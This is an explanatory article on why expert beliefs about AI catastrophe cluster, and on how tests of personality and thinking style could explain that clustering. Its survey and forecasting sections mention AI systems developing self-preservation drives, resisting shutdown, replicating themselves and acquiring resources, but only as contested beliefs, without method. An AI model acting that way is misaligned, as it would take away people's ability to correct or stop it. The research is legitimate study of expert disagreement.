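# Testing whether personality and thinking style explain why beliefs about AI risk cluster

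## Why AI risk beliefs cluster, and what a trait test tries to settle

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about whether very capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. That disagreement involves several narrower questions about AI, called cruxes, whose answers would change a person's overall view of the risk. Five cruxes come up often.

- How soon will AI far exceed human ability in every important field, if it ever does?
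- Will advanced AI have goals of its own, or will it remain a tool?
- How hard is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend?
- Could people switch off a system that began to behave badly?
- Would governments and companies react in time to warning signs?

These questions seem separate. Someone could expect powerful AI within ten years and think it will be easy to control, or think alignment is close to hopeless but powerful AI is two centuries away. Such people exist, but they are rarer than they would be if the answers were unrelated. Someone who is pessimistic on one crux tends to be pessimistic on others. A belief cluster is a set of crux answers that people tend to hold together.

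One explanation for why beliefs about AI risk cluster is that personality and thinking style shape them. A trait is a fairly stable tendency, such as curiosity about strange ideas or a general expectation that technology makes life better, that a psychologist can measure without asking about AI. Such a trait might tilt a person's answer to every crux in the same direction. A trait test measures the traits and the crux answers separately, then checks how far the correlations among the answers fall after controlling for the traits.

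### Two clusters among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to an AI-caused catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and estimated that about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field did the study.

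Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 interviews in which AI researchers had responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Field then turned the top nine objections into survey statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Six of the nine statements appear here in shortened form, with the share of respondents who agreed and the average rating in each professional group.

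| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
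| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field calculated correlations to see which answers went together. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Suppose a café owner records each day how many iced coffees she sells and how many customers sit outside. The correlation is positive if both counts tend to be high on the same days, and it approaches 1 as the points on a graph of the two counts get closer to a rising straight line. It is negative if one count tends to be high when the other is low, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. In a survey, the correlation compares two answers across people instead of two counts across days.

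Field linked two statements wherever their correlation reached 0.25 and was statistically significant, and the links formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought that AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that someone could always turn them off, that the risks were overstated, and that AGI should be built sooner (a preference, not a forecast). Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected self-preservation drives to emerge also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

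Field calls these correlations strong, but two statements needed a correlation of only 0.25 to be linked, which means they could share as little as about 6% of their variation (0.25 squared). Safety researchers were only 9% of the respondents, but their average answers to some statements differ so much from everyone else's that this difference alone probably produces part of the pattern. The clusters are groups of correlated statements and do not sort the 111 respondents into two camps.

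The statement that some AIs may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, fell outside both clusters. A majority (57%) agreed with it, but answers to it had little correlation with answers to the other statements. A taste for unusual ideas should raise agreement with this statement as well as with the warnings about runaway machines. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence against explaining the clusters by that taste alone, especially since it comes from a single survey item.

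Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well. Familiarity with it correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so people who knew the idea were somewhat more worried. With 111 respondents, sampling error alone means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. Another term was "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, at most about 25 people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off our AIs, compared with 41% of the others.

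Field interprets these results as a sign that much skepticism comes from not knowing the literature. It is at least as plausible that people who already worry about AI read more about it because they have more reason to. Either way, exposure to safety ideas could influence several crux answers at once, so it is an alternative to personality as an explanation in any trait study. In this survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three with warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear change in opinion afterwards.

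### Shared disposition and belief-to-belief inference

According to the shared-disposition explanation, crux answers correlate because the same trait influences each of them. According to belief-to-belief inference, they correlate because people reason from one to another. Either could produce the same survey answers. For example, Renske, an invented respondent, is an engineer at a robotics company who thinks AIs will be tools, the off switch will work, the risks are overstated, and AGI should come soon.

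Under the shared-disposition explanation, Renske likes new machines and has little patience with stories about disaster. She shrugged off the warnings about gene editing and nuclear power in much the same way. This general attitude shapes her answer to each AI question separately, and no answer depends on any other. If a colleague persuaded her that AI systems do develop goals, she would still trust the off switch and find the warnings about AI overblown.

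Under belief-to-belief inference, Renske has no special feelings about technology, but years of work on control software convinced her that a program wants nothing. She reasons that such a system will not resist shutdown, so people can always turn it off. It can therefore hardly take over, so the risks are overstated and there is no reason to wait. A gloomy colleague who accepted the same premise would give the same four answers. If someone refuted the premise, Renske would have to rethink everything she had inferred from it.

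If people reason from one question about AI risk to the next, good evidence on one should shift their opinions on several, but if a disposition drives their answers, the same evidence may change only that answer. An observer should also give less weight to a person's pessimism on five questions if the five judgments share a source in temperament than if the person reached them independently.

People talk as though they reason from premise to premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down opinions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They extracted 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence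 is impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The method also separates "root" disagreements from "derivative" ones, which would disappear if the speakers resolved the root. Disagreements would have this structure if people inferred some of their beliefs from others.

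But someone who had long held an opinion because of their temperament could still give an interviewer five orderly premises for it. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. Also, for 76% of the conclusions, the argument contained at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models supplied these premises by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent, so some of the order in these chains comes from the method.

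Both explanations can also be true. Renske's temperament might determine only whether she thinks AIs will have goals, and her other beliefs about AI risk might follow logically from that one.

### Where the trait hypothesis came from

The trait hypothesis arose because long arguments failed to change people's minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

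The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes the project. The organizers chose its 22 participants because they disagreed. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good.

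For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization does not recover. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from policymakers and the public rather than to the skeptics' arguments. The forecasts date from spring 2023 and are now much more useful as a record of how the two groups disagreed than as estimates of the danger.

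Rosenberg and colleagues tested four possible reasons for the gap. Lack of effort or understanding was a poor explanation, because each group could summarize the other's arguments. Differences in short-term expectations explained little. The most promising question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

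Long-term expectations mattered more. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

The fourth possible reason was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. Concerned participants started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both sides argued that long chains of specific events are unlikely, but skeptics applied this to the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group applied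 it to the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. One participant called these starting points "default-success" and "default-failure".

A starting point of this kind could produce a belief cluster by pushing every crux answer the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues do not claim to know where such a starting point comes from, but they list knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible sources. They observed that skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated a great deal by email, which suggests that skeptics may be more conscientious. They add that some early reviewers suspected the concerned group was higher in openness, the trait that covers curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas.

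The participants did not take a personality test. The skeptics' diligence could easily reflect their habits as tournament forecasters, or more free time. It is also unclear why a conscientious person should think extinction less likely. Openness has a more obvious link to the content of the dispute, but its role among the 22 participants remained a guess.

In the comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called ramekin gave an argument for the guess. Ramekin reasoned that the cause of the gap had to stay constant over the eight weeks and affect forecasts for 2100 while leaving those for 2030 mostly unchanged. Personality is stable, and it could affect the 2100 forecasts more because extinction by then is so abstract a question that forecasters have little to base an answer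 on except their general sense of how common bizarre and horrible events are. Ramekin proposed that neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and distress, raises a person's general expectation of danger, while openness makes it easier to entertain strange ideas, including the idea that the end is near.

One result from the collaboration fits this argument badly. When the organizers asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. People with a much stronger general sense of danger should give much higher forecasts on that question too. The groups disagreed far more about what would happen this century, and some further explanation is needed for why a general trait would affect those forecasts so much more than the long-term ones.

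Other comments in the same discussion also bear on the hypothesis, though they predate ramekin's and respond to the post itself. David Mathers objected to the label "worldview", writing that nobody can say the difference is general until someone checks whether the concerned group trusts multi-step arguments on most subjects or only on AI. This is a serious obstacle for the trait hypothesis, because a preference that appears only when the subject is AI is part of what the trait should explain. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, suggested that the concerned position itself requires long arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with all precedent has to explain why, while a doubter can point to the historical record. In that case, the belief would produce the taste for theory, rather than the reverse.

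Stubborn disagreement can have causes other than personality traits. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. Group loyalty, or at least trust in one's own kind of expert, may also matter. Concerned participants in the 2023 project expected to learn a good deal if well-known alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, while the median skeptic expected to learn nothing from this.

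Some people change their views more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues the risk is extreme. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% during the event. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

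A stable trait cannot by itself explain why beliefs change during one event. It could still explain why beliefs cluster, because clustering depends on how people differ from one another. If every newcomer's worry rises by 20 points, the most worried are still the most worried, and worry may correlate with answers to the other cruxes just as it did before.

### What a trait test compares

A researcher needs trait scores and crux answers from the same people to choose between the explanations. Field collected crux answers but did not measure traits. Rosenberg and colleagues had impressions of participants' traits based on their work habits, but the group was too small and too carefully picked to test those impressions.

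In hot weather, the café's customers buy more iced coffee and are more likely to sit outside. Temperature is then a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. The owner can check whether temperature fully explains the correlation by comparing only days with the same temperature. If it does, iced coffee sales and outdoor seating will not correlate on those days. But if sitting in the sun also makes people thirsty enough to order iced coffee, the two will still correlate at any given temperature, because one directly affects the other.

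In the trait test, a trait takes the place of temperature and two cruxes take the place of the counts. For example, pessimism about alignment and pessimism about the off switch might correlate at 0.40. If the correlation fell to 0.05 among people with equal trait scores, that would favor the shared-disposition explanation. If it fell only to 0.38, the measured traits would explain almost none of it. The correlation among people with equal scores is the remaining correlation, and the drop divided by the original 0.40 is the share accounted for.

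Researchers often call this kind of analysis a mediation test, but the name fits only loosely. A mediator is a variable through which one thing influences another. For example, hot weather increases iced coffee sales, and those sales empty the ice bin, so coffee sales are a mediator between the heat and the empty bin. For a personality trait to mediate between two cruxes, a belief about alignment would have to change someone's openness, and that change would then have to alter their view of the off switch. Hardly anyone proposes this. The usual claim is that the trait came first and influenced both beliefs, which makes it a common cause. The calculation can be the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the trait is a mediator or a common cause.

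The result also depends on how well the researcher measures the trait. A measure's reliability is the fraction of its variation that is not random error, from 0 to 1. If four fifths of the variation in the café's thermometer readings comes from real differences in temperature and the rest from random sensor error, the thermometer's reliability is 0.8. Two days with the same reading may then differ by several degrees, and on the hotter day more people will sit outside and more will order iced coffee. Among days with the same reading, the two would still be correlated even if heat were the only cause, and the owner could mistake that correlation for proof that sitting outside makes people thirsty.

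## Measuring the traits separately from opinions about AI

Trait measures can also have a fault called content overlap, which means that their questions are partly about the very belief a researcher hopes to explain. The café owner's thermometer would have a similar fault if it hung just above the espresso machine. Every iced coffee begins with a hot shot of espresso, so a busy day would warm the thermometer whatever the weather. When she compared days with the same reading, she would partly be comparing days with the same coffee sales, and that alone would shrink the correlation between coffee and outdoor seating. She would conclude that the weather explains more than it does.

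Five traits are the main candidates for a common cause of beliefs about AI risk. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and revise them. The fourth trait is openness, which some reviewers of the 2023 adversarial collaboration suspected was higher in the concerned group. Technology optimism is the general expectation that science and technology make life better.

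| Trait | Common measure | Sample item | Scoring | Typical reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | Cognitive Reflection Test, 3 or 7 puzzles | What does the ball cost? (explained below) | Number correct | About 0.70 with 7 puzzles |
| Need for cognition | Need for Cognition Scale, 18 items | "Thinking is not my idea of fun" (reversed) | 1 to 5 per item | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Stanovich and Toplak's scale, 13 items | "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (reversed) | 1 to 6 per item | 0.84, often lower for other short scales |
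| Openness | Revised NEO Personality Inventory, 48 items on openness | "I enjoy working on 'mind-twister'-type puzzles" | 1 to 5 per item | Nearly 0.9 |
| Technology optimism | Optimism items of the Technology Readiness Index | "Technology gives people more control over their daily lives" | 1 to 5 per item | About 0.8 |

Agreeing with a reversed item lowers the score. The reliabilities are values of Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely people's answers to the items of one scale agree. Longer scales tend to have a higher alpha because random errors in single answers cancel out. But alpha cannot reveal a fault that all the items share, because answers can agree closely even when they are all biased in the same way.

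### Cognitive reflection

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced the standard test, which consists of three short puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price of the ball that springs to mind is 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. In another puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the respondent has to work out when it covered half. (The tempting answer is 24 days and the right one is 47.)

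Frederick had good evidence that the puzzles tempt people toward a wrong answer. Some respondents who correctly answered 5 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle had written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favor of 10. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the puzzle, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People who fall for such a puzzle usually don't know it, which is a good reason to test this tendency instead of asking people how careful they are.

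Reflection could affect several cruxes if people's first answers to them are wrong in the same direction. "We could just unplug it" is a quick, comforting answer to the question about the off switch, and "it's only a program" is a similar answer to the question about goals. Someone who checks these answers might become more pessimistic on both questions. But murderous robots from films also come to mind easily, and a reflective person might discount those. The direction of the effect is hard to predict without knowing which quick answers people start from.

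The puzzles also measure intelligence. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, analyzed data from 249 people in Cologne who had taken a seven-puzzle version. This version had a reliability of 0.70, and scores on it correlated at 0.62 with intelligence test scores. High scorers also chose more rationally between pairs of stocks using expert predictions (a correlation of 0.32), but the association shrank by more than half when they controlled for intelligence, age and sex. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, attributes most of the variation in scores to general intelligence and numerical ability, and reports no evidence of a separate reflection factor. The results were similar for versions with verbal puzzles.

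A trait test that uses these puzzles should therefore include an intelligence test. Otherwise a researcher might attribute an effect to reflection when it comes from numerical ability. Numerical ability could be related to AI beliefs for different reasons, for example because it leads people into technical jobs.

The original test is also too easy for some of the people whose beliefs are of most interest. Frederick collected scores from 3,428 respondents, mostly students. At the University of Toledo, 64% solved none of the three puzzles, but at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 48% solved all three. Machine learning researchers probably resemble the MIT respondents, in which case about half would get the top score and the test could not distinguish between them.

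Many respondents will also have seen the puzzles before. Glöckner and Jekel note that people who know the puzzles tend to do better on them, and they chose the seven-puzzle version partly because the added puzzles are less well known. Familiarity would bias the results most if it were more common on one side of the AI debate. The bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, is common in popular writing about cognitive bias. If people who worry about AI read more of that writing, they will look more reflective than they are, and any link the researcher finds between reflection and worry will be partly due to their reading habits. A simple precaution is to ask respondents which puzzles they already knew.

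High scorers may not be careful people in general, either. In the Cologne data, puzzle scores had almost no correlation with self-reported prudence (0.05), diligence (0.05) or perfectionism (0.09), although the prudence questions ask about careful deliberation and impulse control. Frederick's high scorers, however, described themselves as less impulsive than the low scorers did. The evidence is mixed, so a researcher cannot assume that a puzzle score and a questionnaire about caution measure the same thing.

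### Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking

Psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the Need for Cognition Scale in 1982, and a shorter 18-item version followed in 1984. Respondents rate how well statements about thinking describe them. Reliability is high for this kind of questionnaire. For a similar 20-item scale of self-reported rational thinking, *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* cites reliability values between 0.86 and 0.90 from earlier research.

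The need for cognition scale measures how much people enjoy thinking, which is different from how good they are at it or how fair they are to the other side. The case for catastrophe usually has several steps, and someone who enjoys long arguments is more likely to read all of it. Need for cognition might therefore increase pessimism on every crux the argument covers. The effect should be clearest in the general public, where most people have never encountered the argument, and weaker among AI researchers, many of whom have. It could also disappear among people who have read equally long replies by skeptics.

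Actively open-minded thinking is closer to fairness. Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale in 1997, building on work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recommend a 13-item version in which eight items are reverse-scored. One item is "People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information". Respondents choose one of six levels of agreement, with no neutral midpoint. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the scale's reliability at 0.84 from earlier data on 12 of the items.

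Other short versions have often done worse. A seven-item version in *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* had a reliability of 0.61, and a ten-item version in *Cognitive styles and psi* reached 0.73. *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a study of attitudes to genome-edited food, reported 0.70 in the United States and 0.62 in Switzerland for a scale that had earlier reached 0.86. One item, about whether experts admit uncertainty, correlated negatively with the rest of the scale in both countries. The choice of version therefore affects how reliably the trait is measured.

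It is hard to predict which way open-mindedness should shift people's views on the cruxes. Open-minded people follow the evidence they see, so two of them who have read different things could move in opposite directions. Most people probably start by assuming that the future will resemble the past, and a willingness to give up that assumption might favor pessimism slightly. But that is a much weaker reason to expect open-minded people to lean the same way than we have for technology optimists.

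Stanovich and Toplak also report that open-mindedness scores correlated with all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, and predicted 17 of them even after they controlled for cognitive ability. But the scores do not predict myside bias, the tendency to search for and judge evidence in favor of what one already thinks, which open-mindedness ought to prevent. This should worry anyone who wants to use the scale on a heated subject. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that open-mindedness helps with beliefs people hold lightly but not with convictions, to which they are emotionally committed. Someone who has spent ten years building powerful AI, or warning against it, probably has convictions about it. Open-mindedness might then have little influence on the crux answers of professionals and more on those of people who have barely considered the subject.

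Self-flattery is also a problem for both questionnaires, because few people like to describe themselves as closed-minded or bored by thought. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) argue in *The Ideological Turing Test* that self-report is especially unsuitable for open-mindedness, because noticing that you lack it takes some ability to step outside your own point of view. Self-flattery doesn't affect correlations if it raises everyone's score equally, but it can distort them if one group has learned to value the trait more than another group has. Some online communities that discuss AI risk make a point of stating an opponent's case in its strongest form and of changing one's mind in public. Their members might agree with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" less often than other people do, even if they don't change their minds more often.

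### Openness and technology optimism

Paul Costa and Robert McCrae's 1992 Revised NEO Personality Inventory has 240 items, including 48 on openness that cover six facets: fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas and values. If open people entertain strange ideas more easily, as ramekin argued, they might find it more plausible that AI will have goals, resist shutdown and overtake humanity soon. But a machine that cures every disease is also a strange idea, so openness could make both extreme outcomes more believable without making a person more pessimistic overall.

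The total score is too broad to test this argument well, since a love of painting and poetry raises it as much as a taste for odd theories. The ideas facet is more relevant, but Stanovich and Toplak removed its items from their open-mindedness scale because the items were closer to need for cognition. The mind-twister item in the table, for example, could belong to either questionnaire. A researcher who uses only the ideas facet therefore measures need for cognition almost twice.

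Technology optimism has the most direct link to the cruxes. Someone who expects technology to turn out well should expect engineers to solve alignment, the off switch to work and institutions to cope. The optimism items of the Technology Readiness Index, which the marketing researcher A. Parasuraman published in 2000, cover the benefits of technology in daily life. In the World Values Survey, people in dozens of countries rate the statement "Because of science and technology, there will be more opportunities for the next generation" from 1 to 10.

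The crux about timing is an exception. An optimist may well expect technology to advance quickly as well as safely, and so expect very capable AI soon. But in Field's survey, the safety researchers were the least likely to think that AGI was too far away to worry about. If technology optimism were the only source of the belief cluster, the people least worried about AI might be the ones who expect AGI soonest, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. A researcher can check this by analyzing each crux separately before combining them into a single pessimism score.

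The optimism items also measure a person's circumstances. Renske, the engineer in the earlier example, might agree that technology gives people control over their lives because she earns a good living from it. Someone with the same temperament who lost a job to a machine might disagree.

### How far the thinking-style measures overlap

People who score high on one thinking-style measure often score high on another, but the overlap is far from complete. Among about 400 Americans who took a questionnaire with separate sections, open-mindedness correlated at 0.33 with enjoyment of effortful thinking and at −0.46 with trust in intuition. Open-mindedness and enjoyment of effortful thinking therefore share about 11% of their variation (0.33 squared). A model with several distinct thinking styles also fitted the answers much better than one with a single scale from intuitive to analytic.

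The measures also differ in how strongly they predict beliefs. In August 2020 surveys of about 1,000 Canadians and 1,100 Americans, open-mindedness correlated with false beliefs about COVID-19 at −0.52 in Canada and −0.58 in the US, while scores on six reflection puzzles correlated at only −0.26 and −0.30. If a researcher used only the puzzles and found no effect on AI beliefs, open-mindedness could still affect them.

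Some of the overlap comes from how psychologists built the scales. The 1997 open-mindedness scale borrowed items from the ideas and values facets of openness, so part of its correlation with openness comes from identical questions. The older scales probably also measure more than one thing. Brand and colleagues describe one analysis that split a long version into four dimensions, including dogmatism and liberalism, and another that found no set of its 41 items that could validly rank people by open-mindedness. In response to the first analysis, Stanovich and Toplak note that they have since dropped the items behind three of the four dimensions.

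### How the word "belief" inflated a correlation

The best-documented case of content overlap in these scales concerns religion. Stanovich and Toplak had usually found correlations of −0.25 to −0.40 between open-mindedness and religiosity in their own studies. Other researchers then reported much stronger ones, from about −0.58 to −0.70. Correlations that strong between two imperfect measures would suggest that being religious and closed-minded are almost the same thing.

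Stanovich and Toplak traced much of the difference to "belief revision" items, which are about how a person should treat evidence against a belief, such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". These items made up between a quarter and a third of Stanovich and Toplak's own scales, but between half and 71% of the short versions used in the studies with the highest correlations.

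No item mentioned religion, but each respondent had to decide what "belief" meant, and Stanovich and Toplak argue that religious respondents tended to think of their faith. A secular respondent could think of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli, and readily agree to revise it. The religious respondent was in effect answering a harder question. Stanovich and Toplak add that the scale's designers were all secular, and would have noticed the problem sooner if it had worked against people like themselves.

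Experiments support this explanation. Stanovich and Toplak found that the word "belief" affected highly religious people differently and inflated the correlation with religious belief. When Gordon Pennycook and colleagues replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation fell from −0.42 to −0.20, which reduced the shared variation from about 18% to 4%. The belief revision items were also no better than the others at predicting superstition or belief in conspiracy theories, so they added little to the scale to offset the distortion.

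The same fault is more obvious in the values facet of openness. On one of its items, respondents score high by rejecting the idea that people should "look to our religious authorities for decisions on moral issues". Stanovich and Toplak point out that there is no matching item about deference to secular authorities, such as university ethicists. Part of any correlation between this facet and religiosity therefore comes from the questions themselves.

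Rewording does not remove every correlation with a worldview, and it does not need to. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak still found a correlation of 0.36 between the 13-item scale and political liberalism. To check whether the scale was merely measuring liberalism, they chose nine doubtful or disputed claims that tend to appeal to liberals, such as the claim that Donald Trump's campaign staged the 2024 attempt on his life. Liberals were more likely to believe each claim. Open-minded respondents were not significantly more likely to believe any of them and were significantly less likely to believe five. The scale therefore measures something besides political sympathy, though the test does not show how much of the 0.36 correlation is free of distortion.

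### How the same fault could arise with AI

In a survey about AI, the word "technology" could cause the same problem that "belief" caused in the studies of religion. When asked whether technology makes life better, a vaccine researcher may think of vaccines, while an AI safety researcher may think of the systems they consider dangerous and disagree, even if they are enthusiastic about every other technology. The survey will then record the safety researcher as pessimistic about technology in general. Controlling for technology optimism will remove much of the correlation between the cruxes, because the supposed trait score already contains an opinion about AI.

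Content overlap is a matter of degree. The last item in this table is invented, and the others come from the measures above.

| Overlap | Item | How an opinion about AI could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | The bat-and-ball puzzle | The ball costs 5 cents whatever a person thinks of AI |
| Slight | "Thinking is not my idea of fun" | A person who reads about AI risk for pleasure may have that in mind |
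| Moderate | "Certain opinions are just too important to abandon" | A person may take their conviction about AI as the opinion in question |
| Strong | "Because of science and technology, there will be more opportunities for the next generation" | A person who expects AI to destroy civilization within decades can hardly agree |
| Severe | "New technologies such as artificial intelligence will make life better" | The item asks for an opinion about AI |

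The fourth item shows that removing the words "artificial intelligence" is not enough. A general forecast about the next generation includes a forecast about AI, and for someone who expects a catastrophe the AI part dominates. The 13-item open-mindedness scale also needs care, because seven of its items are still about revising one's views, a larger share than in the longer scales. Changing "belief" to "opinion" reduced the problem with religion, but "opinion" may bring AI to mind for people who argue about it at work.

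A researcher can test for this fault as Pennycook and colleagues did. Half the respondents, chosen at random, could rate statements about "technology", while the other half rate the same statements about medicines, household appliances and transport. If the second version correlates much less with the cruxes, thoughts of AI were probably affecting answers to the first. The comparison is imperfect because a list of particular inventions may also measure a general attitude less well.

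The nine political claims suggest another check. The researcher could include a few exaggerated reports of AI accidents, which people who fear AI might be tempted to believe. If high scorers on an open-mindedness scale accept these reports as readily as pessimists do, the scale may be measuring agreement with pessimists. If high scorers reject the reports despite being somewhat more pessimistic than average, that suggests the scale measures something else.

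### Keeping the measurements independent

Even a trait scale with no AI content can be too closely tied to the crux questions if people answer both in the same way. Some people tend to agree with any statement. In Field's survey, they would agree both that AIs will be tools and that we can always turn them off, which would add to the correlation between those two answers. They would also agree that technology improves life. Controlling for technology optimism would then remove the part of the correlation that comes from this habit of agreeing, and the researcher would mistakenly attribute that part to optimism.

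Reversed items help because a habit of agreeing raises the score on some items and lowers it on others. But they create a smaller problem, since positively and negatively worded items tend to form separate groups even when they are about the same thing. Using different answer formats for the traits and the cruxes is safer. For example, a study could measure the traits with puzzles and rating scales, and the cruxes with probabilities or dates.

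Timing matters too, because a respondent who has just said that AI will probably kill everyone may feel some pressure to sound gloomy about technology a minute later. Separating the sessions, as in the Cologne data, is a practical way to avoid this. Participants took the puzzles, the intelligence test and the personality questionnaire online when they joined the laboratory's pool of volunteers, and did the stock-picking task in a separate study. People in a trait test could likewise complete the trait measures weeks before they learn that the research is about AI. This would prevent them from adjusting their trait answers to fit their crux answers, but it cannot undo the influence of opinions about AI that they already had. A second session also costs money, and some people will not come back for it.

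Behavioral tasks can measure a trait without asking people to describe themselves. Brand and colleagues measured open-mindedness by how well people can argue for the other side. They asked 600 people in Britain to write three reasons for their own position on veganism, COVID-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three reasons that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the arguments without knowing which side had written them. For example, a vegan's argument against veganism passed if non-vegans agreed with it at least as much as they typically agreed with arguments by real non-vegans. The pass rate was about 71% for veganism, 65% for Brexit and 54% for vaccines.

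People can't improve their scores on this task by flattering themselves, but it is less certain that the task measures open-mindedness. Participants who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed, a difference of only three percentage points. On veganism, 70% of those who passed by a stricter standard disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but by the standard described above the figures were 58% and 56%.

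A test of the trait would have to use a topic other than AI, because arguing about AI would also draw on people's opinions about it. Yet Brand and colleagues doubt that open-mindedness is a stable trait, and think it may depend on a person's experience of each subject. David Mathers raised a similar doubt about the concerned group's trust in long arguments, which might be limited to arguments about AI. If these doubts are justified, a person's skill at arguing about veganism may reveal little about how they think about AI. A low correlation between the task and the cruxes could then mean either that open-mindedness does not affect AI beliefs or that open-mindedness about one subject does not carry over to another.

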